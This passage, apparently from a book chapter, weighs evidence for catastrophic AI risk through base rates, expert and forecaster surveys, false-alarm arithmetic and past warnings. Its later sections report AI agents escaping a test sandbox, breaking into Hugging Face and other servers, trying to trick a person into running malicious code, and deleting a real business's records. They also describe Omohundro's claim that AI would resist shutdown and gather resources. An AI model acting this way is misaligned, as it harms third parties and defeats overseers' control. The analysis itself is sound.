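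Nuclear war is the case people discuss most. Turchin considers three typical waiting times for a global nuclear war, of 10, 100 and 1,000 years. If we treat these as medians, the chance of no such war in eighty years is 0.4 percent, 57 percent and 95 percent respectively, so the record is strong evidence against 10 years. Turchin prefers 100 years to 1,000 because of a version of the doomsday argument, which is that if wars were so rare, it would be odd to find ourselves so early in the nuclear age. Without that argument, the record slightly favours 1,000 years.

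Close calls are harder to interpret than disasters, since nobody died in most of them. *Nuclear fine tuning how many worlds have been destroyed* treats the many nuclear close calls as a reason to distrust the survival record. *We live in the luckiest timeline* lists 42 nuclear close calls and 57 laboratory leaks, but says that very few of these events would have ended humanity.

*What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* tries to turn a list of nuclear close calls into a probability of war. It reports that other fields have about 100 close calls for every real accident. It then assumes many more nuclear close calls than we know about, and concludes that war was very probable and that we live in an improbable world where it didn't happen. With the 42 known cases, however, the same ratio gives an expected 0.42 wars and about a 66 percent chance of none. The alarming conclusion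 depends on the assumed cases, and nobody has shown that the ratio holds for nuclear weapons.

### Looking for other civilisations

All this evidence comes from one planet. Other civilisations would be a better sample, because most of them could have destroyed themselves without affecting whether we exist. If we found the ruins of a thousand civilisations, we would learn a lot about the risks of technology.

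So far we have found no sign of alien civilisations, living or extinct. Hanson (1998) argued in *The Great Filter* that this absence is a warning. He lists nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilisation that spreads through space, including the first self-copying molecules, complex cells, sex and animals with big brains. Humanity has reached the eighth. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, so Hanson expects at least some members of an advanced species to colonise other stars and visibly change them. None of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced such colonists, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. He calls the whole obstacle the Great Filter.

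If the hardest step is behind us, we have already been lucky, but if it is ahead, almost every civilisation at our stage fails. Finding independently evolved life on Mars would therefore be bad news, because it would show that one of the early steps is easy. In a 1996 mailing-list exchange, someone suggested that ruthless AI systems might be the filter. Hanson answered that a filter ahead of us would leave humanity only a 1 in 10^20 chance of starting a wave of colonisation, but he thought that most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence.

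*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) replies that the lack of signs of alien civilisations should hardly surprise us. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, such as the share of planets that develop life, using a single best guess for each. The paper uses a made-up example to show why this is misleading. Nine factors each lie between 0 and 0.2, and their product is the probability that a star has a civilisation. If we set every factor to its average of 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and an empty one is practically impossible. If we instead let each factor vary over its whole range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

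The real uncertainty is far greater, most of all about how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues think reasonable estimates of this could differ by 200 orders of magnitude. After accounting for the lack of any sign of alien civilizations, they put the probability that we are alone in our galaxy at 53 to 99.6 percent, depending on which observations they use. The probability that we are alone in the observable universe ranges from 39 to 85 percent.

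They also calculated which factors we should revise, given that we have detected no other civilisations. Their median estimate for the share of planets that develop life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median lifetime of a detectable civilisation falls by a factor of about 2 at most. When a product turns out to be small, the most likely reason is the factor we knew least about. The lack of detections is therefore only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. This would change if scientists narrowed their uncertainty about the past steps to less than about 7 orders of magnitude.

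The empty sky is even weaker evidence about AI. Hanson's colonists could be machine intelligences, so an AI that killed its makers and spread through space would be as visible as its makers would have been. AI could explain the empty sky only if it nearly always destroyed its makers and then stayed at home or stopped working. If we are alone, nobody else has built an AI whose fate we could study.

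## Separating popular panics from expert risk assessments

Our history is too short to show how dangerous AI is, and we have no other civilisation to learn from, so many people turn to specialists. These people argue that monks, villagers and newspaper editors feared the old machines, whereas many of the people who fear AI build it for a living. If so, the old panics are the wrong reference class for fears about AI.

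There is some evidence that fear of AI isn't an ordinary popular panic, in which we would expect the public to be the most frightened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), three groups estimated the probability that, by 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 35 percent for the public, 62 percent for AI experts and 70 percent for superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions.

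The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI in general, even though experts are more pessimistic about one specific kind of disaster. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years.

### Five questions to ask about a warning

An expert risk assessment is a reasoned estimate by specialists that names a mechanism of harm and can be checked. Five questions help to tell one from a panic:

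1. Who is giving the warning, and do they study the thing that is supposed to do the harm?
2. By what steps would the harm happen?
3. How likely is it, how bad would it be, and by when?
4. What could we observe that would show the warning to be wrong?
5. What does the speaker gain if people believe it?

Herbert Samuel's warning that films caused "much of the rise" in juvenile crime does badly on most of these criteria, because he was a politician and his claim is hard to test. Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer does well. They were chemists, and they described each reaction by which gases from spray cans would destroy ozone in the stratosphere, so other chemists could measure those reactions.

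The fifth question, about motive, is the least useful. As Edison's warnings about electricity showed, a motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't determine whether the claim is true.

A warning can also pass all five tests and still be wrong. How much a warning from specialists should worry us depends mainly on how often they issue similar warnings about harmless things.

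### The false-alarm rate

Suppose that 1 technology in 100 is seriously dangerous, and that specialists warn about half of the dangerous ones and 2 percent of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 technologies, 10 are dangerous and 990 are harmless. The specialists warn about 5 of the dangerous ones and roughly 20 of the harmless ones, so about 20 percent of the technologies they warn about are dangerous.

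If their false-alarm rate is 20 percent instead, they warn about 198 harmless technologies, and the probability drops to 5 in 203, or about 2.5 percent.

| False-alarm rate | Correct warnings | False alarms | Probability that a warned-of technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| 5% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 20% | 5 | 198 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5 | 495 | 1% |

The last row is like the bad smoke detector: a warning leaves us at the 1 percent we started with.

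Spotting more of the real dangers helps much less than avoiding false alarms. If specialists warned about all ten dangerous technologies but kept the 20 percent false-alarm rate, the probability that a warning was correct would rise only from 2.5 to 4.8 percent, because harmless technologies are so much more common that even a small share of them can outnumber the dangerous ones.

The false-alarm rate is different from the share of warnings that are false. In the top row, the specialists wrongly warn about only 2 in 100 harmless technologies, yet 80 percent of their warnings are false. As with the smoke detector, alarms can deserve attention even when most of them are false.

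Nobody has measured this rate for warnings of catastrophe. Mazur's study of health controversies suggests that specialists do better than other people, but his cases were mostly ordinary risks. The cases that follow show how specialists go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate the rate because they were chosen for being well known.

### Ehrlich's famines

The optimist's best example of a failed expert warning is the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast, in *The Population Bomb* (1968), that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people that decade.

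Ehrlich's famine forecast can't count as a heeded warning. He had written that the famines would come despite any crash programme, so by his own account no response could have prevented them. The main reason they didn't come was the short, high-yielding wheat that the agronomist Norman Borlaug had bred in Mexico. India and Pakistan were already importing the seed in the mid-1960s, before Ehrlich's book was published. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

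Ehrlich's warning does rather well on the five questions. He was a scientist, he named a mechanism, and he gave a number and a date, which is why we can say definitely that he was wrong. His weakness was on the first question, because he studied butterflies rather than farming. But William Paddock, an agronomist, had made nearly the same forecast a year earlier in *Famine 1975!*, written with his brother Paul, so an expert on farming did no better.

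In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that raw materials would not become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked five metals, and by 1990 all five had fallen in price after inflation, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Later researchers found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most other ten-year periods since 1900. The bet was a fair test, but the result was partly luck, which makes it weaker evidence than people suggest when they cite it as proof that pessimists don't understand markets.

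### Asilomar

In the 1970s, molecular biologists raised an alarm about their own work. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking everyone to pause the riskiest kinds of gene-splicing.

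In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could restart. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier work needed sealed rooms, filtered air and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying the genes for powerful toxins. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into official guidelines in 1976.

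The guidelines were loosened from 1979 onwards because scientists had tested the feared dangers. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was so weak that specialists doubted anyone could make it cause an epidemic, even on purpose. When government researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and gave them to mice, the altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Biologists also learned that most animal genes would not work in *E. coli* because they contain stretches that bacteria can't process. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria.

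The alarm proved false for most of the experiments that scientists had paused. The pause delayed some laboratories by a year or two and created a lot of paperwork, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon said he regretted signing. But nobody knew in 1974 whether the experiments were dangerous, and the biologists chose precautions they could remove as evidence came in. They had a big advantage over people who worry about AI, because they could test the danger on mice in sealed laboratories.

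The organisers also left deliberate misuse off the agenda, so the biologists focused on the accident that would not have happened and set aside the risk that people worry about today. Engineered pathogens are now one of the two technologies most often named as capable of causing extinction.

### The year-2000 fault

Many programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. Well before 2000, shops had trouble with bank cards that expired that year. Nobody disputes this mechanism, but people disagree about how much harm the fault would have done if companies and governments hadn't spent a few hundred billion dollars on repairs.

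As we saw, the countries that spent little and had little trouble are a poor comparison. The faults that people missed are better evidence because they show what happened when a fault went unrepaired. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave about 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The United States lost the use of some spy-satellite data for a few days. These were serious failures, but staff could contain each one, and none caused others.

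The two parts of the Y2K warning came from different people. Programmers said that unrepaired software would fail, and they were right. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70 percent, and other writers expected power cuts and empty shops. These forecasters had to guess how thousands of separate faults would combine and how quickly people would fix them, and knowing how a date field works helped little with that.

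Repair probably did prevent a lot of harm to companies, patients and taxpayers. There is little evidence that it prevented the collapse of society.

### Experts who saw no danger

Specialists also miss things. Ernest Rutherford had good reason to dismiss atomic power in 1933. His team split atoms by firing protons at them, and nearly all the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. He was right about protons, but James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter an atom easily, and Leo Szilard realised that an atom that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could start a chain reaction. Other scientists split uranium with neutrons in 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942.

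Rutherford knew more about atoms than almost anybody, and he reasoned correctly from the mechanisms he knew. But when experts say they see no way something could happen, they can rule out only the ways they have thought of.

The false-alarm arithmetic also shows that a technology isn't necessarily safe just because specialists haven't warned about it. If 1 percent of technologies are dangerous and specialists warn about only half of those, a technology they don't warn about still has a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous.

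Szilard later described a 1939 conversation in which two physicists judged the same probability differently. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was a remote possibility. When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said about 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent isn't remote if we might die of it.

### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the median answer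 was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers put the probability at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

A year earlier, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) had found a median of 5 percent among 2,778 researchers. The researchers were probably not reacting to the alarm of September 2026, since they had answered 21 months before it.

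These researchers disagree on what to do. When AI Impacts asked what speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose faster than now, 34 percent slower and 29 percent the current speed. They also worry more about some other risks than about extinction. For the next thirty years, 83 percent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

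These results are compatible with another survey that seems to contradict them. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. Karanam, a member of the team, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most are not concerned about the existential threat. AI Impacts instead asked researchers how likely they think the worst outcome is. A driver who thinks she has a 1 percent chance of dying in a crash might still name her mortgage as her main worry.

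The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is closer to a formal assessment because it reviews research instead of collecting opinions. It found that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. That finding is about present systems, so it doesn't conflict with a 10 percent risk from future ones. The report also came out before July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

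*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a 272-member panel organised by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Initiative. NDTV reports that the panel's members saw a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless safeguards improve. They counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A very expensive cyberattack would qualify without killing anyone, so this 10 percent measures something very different from the AI Impacts 10 percent.

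### The superforecasters' lower estimates

The best evidence against the researchers' figures comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. In its 2022 tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, the AI experts' median estimate was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent, and months of argument hardly changed either.

To find out why, Forecasting Research Institute staff ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would report that an AI system could copy itself,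 acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer to a question like that would be expected to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap.

The groups disagreed more about how soon AI could go badly than about whether it could. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction or another severe setback for humanity within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

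Much of this difference comes from how the two groups used history. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes and how rarely anything threatens the whole species, and they wanted strong evidence before moving far from that base rate. The concerned group started from what machines more capable than people could do. The sceptics were therefore using a careful form of the argument from past panics, so someone who cites both the historical record and the superforecasters against the risk of extinction is partly counting the same evidence twice.

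The concerned side has the same problem. If ten independent groups of specialists each gave a warning with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, as in the 20 percent row above, the probability of danger would rise from 1 percent to about 99 percent. If all ten gave the warning because the same book had convinced them, it would rise only to about 2.5 percent. AI researchers read each other's work, so hundreds of similar survey answers are far weaker evidence than hundreds of separate investigations.

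By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall, so neither group's record is a reason to prefer its extinction estimate. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, however. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and the specialists 24.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

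The forecasters consider AI more dangerous if it progresses quickly, though being wrong about speed doesn't prove that they are wrong about danger. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. Anyone who gave a low estimate because they expected slow progress now has a reason to raise it.

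| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | The same | 0.12% |
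| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% |

Most of these rows are not directly comparable, because "disempowerment" includes futures in which everybody is alive but no longer in charge.

### Can AI researchers judge extinction?

Critics say that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on human extinction. The Y2K bug supports their point, since programmers were right that the software was faulty, but the people who predicted collapse were wrong.

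For AI to cause human extinction, it would also have to succeed at tasks outside computer science. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that an AI system might make deadly organisms in an automated laboratory. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks it could trick a person into making a virus. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that either approach would work. He compares the task to building with Lego without instructions, when one misplaced piece ruins the whole model, and says that if it were easy, designing drugs would be too.

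Xing's objection is good evidence that today's systems, or slightly better ones, couldn't easily do it. It is less convincing against the kind of system Soares and Larsen have in mind, which would be much better at biology than any human. Whether anyone will build such a system is a question for AI researchers, so a survey of only one kind of specialist can't settle the matter.

The estimates are also unreliable. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade doesn't seem unreasonable, but he added in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times, 2026). Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply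 than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. In another study, members of the public put the risk of extinction at 5 percent when asked for a percentage, but at about 1 in 15 million when they first saw examples of rare events and had to answer in the form "1 in X".

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys, Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001 percent and wants a round number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. She accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but thinks they refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and the evidence supports this modest use of the survey.

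Another objection is that nobody could show these forecasts to be wrong. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable so that they don't become like religious arguments. This is a fair objection to an undated 10 percent risk of extinction, which is consistent with anything we could observe, and nobody would be left to record an extinction. But a 0.12 percent risk can't be tested either, and neither can the statement that AI will be fine. Parts of each view can be tested, such as whether AI systems deceive their testers or resist being shut down, and warnings that include such predictions deserve more weight.

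### Who worries, and who answers surveys

People who fear AI may be more likely to study its dangers, so specialists in AI safety may have been worried before they entered the field. At a public event at Harvard about the risk of extinction from AI, the audience answered a question close to the AI Impacts one before the talks began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40 and 60 percent, at least eight times the median among AI researchers in 2023. In the 2022 tournament, 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had been to meetings of the effective altruism movement, which takes the risk of extinction very seriously.

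The surveys by AI Impacts avoid the worst of this, because they invite everyone who has published in certain journals or conferences. But the response rate in 2024 was 10 percent. About 760 people put the risk at 10 percent or more, which is under 4 percent of the nearly 20,000 addresses that were sent invitations. If the other 90 percent had ignored the invitation because they thought the idea was silly, the headline figure would be worthless.

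Grace gives several reasons to think that most did not. The invitation to the 2023 survey mentioned only the future of AI progress. About 95 percent of those who answered one question went on to the end, so few people left in disgust when extinction came up. Most important, researchers who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 percent, the same as the whole group. People like that are unlikely to have joined in order to raise the alarm. (This check used the 2023 answers, so it doesn't directly support the 10 percent of 2024.)

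Some researchers did decline to take the survey because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined, objecting that many of them assume AI is an existential threat. Grace thinks such refusals are too rare to matter much.

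Selection can also work in the other direction, since people who are convinced that AI will kill everyone may refuse to work on it, while people who expect it to cure diseases are happy to. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least worried were the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or perhaps people who find the arguments weak don't bother to learn them. Astral Codex Ten argues that for every bias towards alarm, someone can name an opposite bias towards ignoring frightening problems, and that deciding which is stronger is as hard as the original question.

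### Who gains from alarm?

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. When Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, some people called it fear marketing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

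Other people called the same post a public-relations disaster, which is at least as plausible an interpretation. Hubinger had said that his employer has no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under human control, a statement that could worry investors. The warnings have also encouraged politicians who want to restrict the industry, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence. An established company might still welcome strict rules if they hurt its smaller rivals more.

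Marketing might explain why a chief executive talks about extinction on television, but it doesn't explain why Coxon resigned, or why university researchers gave similar answers to a survey that paid them at most $50. People who play down the danger can have a stake too. Yann LeCun, who calls an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, runs his own AI company.

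## Scoring earlier warnings about AI

The most direct version of the argument from past panics uses AI's own record instead of the history of trains or printing. Critics argue that people have warned about AI for years and no catastrophe has followed, so we should discount the latest warnings. Earlier AI warnings are in one respect a better reference class than warnings about older machines, because the technology is the same and often so are the people giving the warnings. Critics call these warnings crying wolf, after Aesop's shepherd boy, who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when a wolf did attack.

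### The charge and the reply

In August 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", in a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). By his account, they had predicted that one AI model would start improving itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He said that the leading models instead had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were becoming good at different things. But Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as saying that "this could change".

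Others have been less careful. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, claims that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, lists warnings about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and concludes, "None of that has come to pass." But three months before that article appeared on 8 October, a group of AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company. Jones also cites Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's forecast that a man would walk on Mars within ten. Both forecasts failed, but they were promises rather than warnings.

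The usual reply is that most of the accused never predicted a disaster by a date that has already passed. The best-known warnings of 2023 gave no date at all. Geoffrey Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. In late 2024, somebody who worries about AI asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since failed, and received none. (This is weak evidence, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them shared the same worries.)

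Critics also tend to treat a call for regulation as a forecast. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 calculations, a threshold that existing models had already passed without doing great harm. The threshold now looks far too low, but people can propose rules as a precaution without predicting that harm will happen soon.

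A warning without a date can't fail, but it also can't come true on time, so it doesn't show that the person who gave it is good at forecasting.

### A scoring procedure

We can make the dispute more precise by applying the same five rules to every claim:

1. Quote or closely paraphrase the claim as its author made it, since headlines often exaggerate.
2. Find the date by which it should come true, and any conditions.
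3. Decide what would count as failure, ideally before looking at the outcome.
4. Record whether anyone acted on the warning. If they did, look for cases where nobody took the precaution.
5. Score dismissals in the same way as warnings.

The claims below are well known, so we can't use the share that proves right to estimate how often warnings about AI are right in general.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write coherent paragraphs. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was holding back the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as spam and fake news, and described the decision as an experiment. According to The Gradient's *OpenAI*, the media coverage was about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI,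 and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reports that many academics, by contrast, called the model nothing special and accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, a plan that MIT Technology Review dates to May. Between February and August, it released versions about 8 percent, a quarter and half the size of the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) said that malicious use of the half-size version could change the company's plans. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" (OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*).

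The warning was therefore wrong about GPT-2. The delayed release doesn't explain the error, because anyone could download the full model from November onwards, and no wave of fake news followed. But OpenAI had also said that misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent, and it did. By 2024 the company was closing accounts that used ChatGPT for scams and covert propaganda. The academics' dismissal now looks at least as mistaken, since ChatGPT was developed from the same line of models.

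### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused, and far more powerful systems followed.

The letter gets no score, although people often cite it as a failed alarm. It asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation, but it predicted no outcome and gave no date, so we can't say what would count as failure.

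It did include one testable claim about the present, that not even the developers could understand, predict or reliably control their systems. The events of 2026 support that claim.

### Fakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years. It expected AI to make fakes easier to produce and warned that they could badly disrupt elections in several countries. This is a good warning to score because it has a deadline, January 2026.

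A few days later, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. American regulators soon declared such calls illegal, and twenty technology companies promised to fight election fakes. But the expected flood of fakes didn't come. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the false information that its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Romania came closest to a disrupted election. Its constitutional court annulled a presidential vote in December 2024, but mainly because of hidden campaigning on social media, not AI fakes.

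Precautions probably helped a little, but they were too patchy to explain such a large gap between forecast and outcome. The warning was mostly wrong. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made the same mistake in his 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got nearly everything right, but says the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen.

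### Novices and pathogens

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that started almost exactly two years later.

Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly students with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly split them into two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet with chatbots blocked. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, each person worked alone on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which materials to use, and the staff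 who assessed the samples did not know who had used a chatbot.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the chatbot group did so (5.2 percent), and five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the chatbot group (about 21 people) and 12 percent of the internet group would succeed. The chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

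The chatbots may still have helped. Their users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3) and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimate that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes the ratio of 2.25 that the forecasters expected. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

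The result also depends on the kind of work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet.

Heeding the warning can't explain this result, because the researchers used chatbots without the filters that companies add to block dangerous requests. The trial is fairly good evidence that chatbots did not turn novices into virologists in the summer of 2025. It is weaker evidence about the rest of Amodei's period, when the models were better, and about trained biologists. Hong and colleagues advise against using it to estimate the worst case.

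### Agents that exceed their instructions

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system pursuing almost any goal would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, break into other machines and gather resources. His example was a robot built only to play chess. He didn't say when this would happen, but he named specific behaviors that we can check for.

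In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, apparently to look for answers to the test. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, ran their own code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

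In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported other cases of unauthorised actions by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, one agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its models had internet access by mistake during security tests. In one, a model reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, then downloaded user data and deleted records.

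On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. But after the July attack, OpenAI itself had admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. So people had heard the warning but took too few precautions.

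Omohundro was right about break-ins. The agents also obtained passwords and computing power, and Russell says they took over a large part of OpenAI's own systems. But these agents were doing hacking tests, so they were already trying to break into something. That makes the incidents less surprising than a chess robot breaking into something would be.

Some alarms about agents have been wrong, even since July. After computer failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated an acquaintance's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

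### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. Kokotajlo therefore thought at the time that there was about a 50 percent chance things would take longer.

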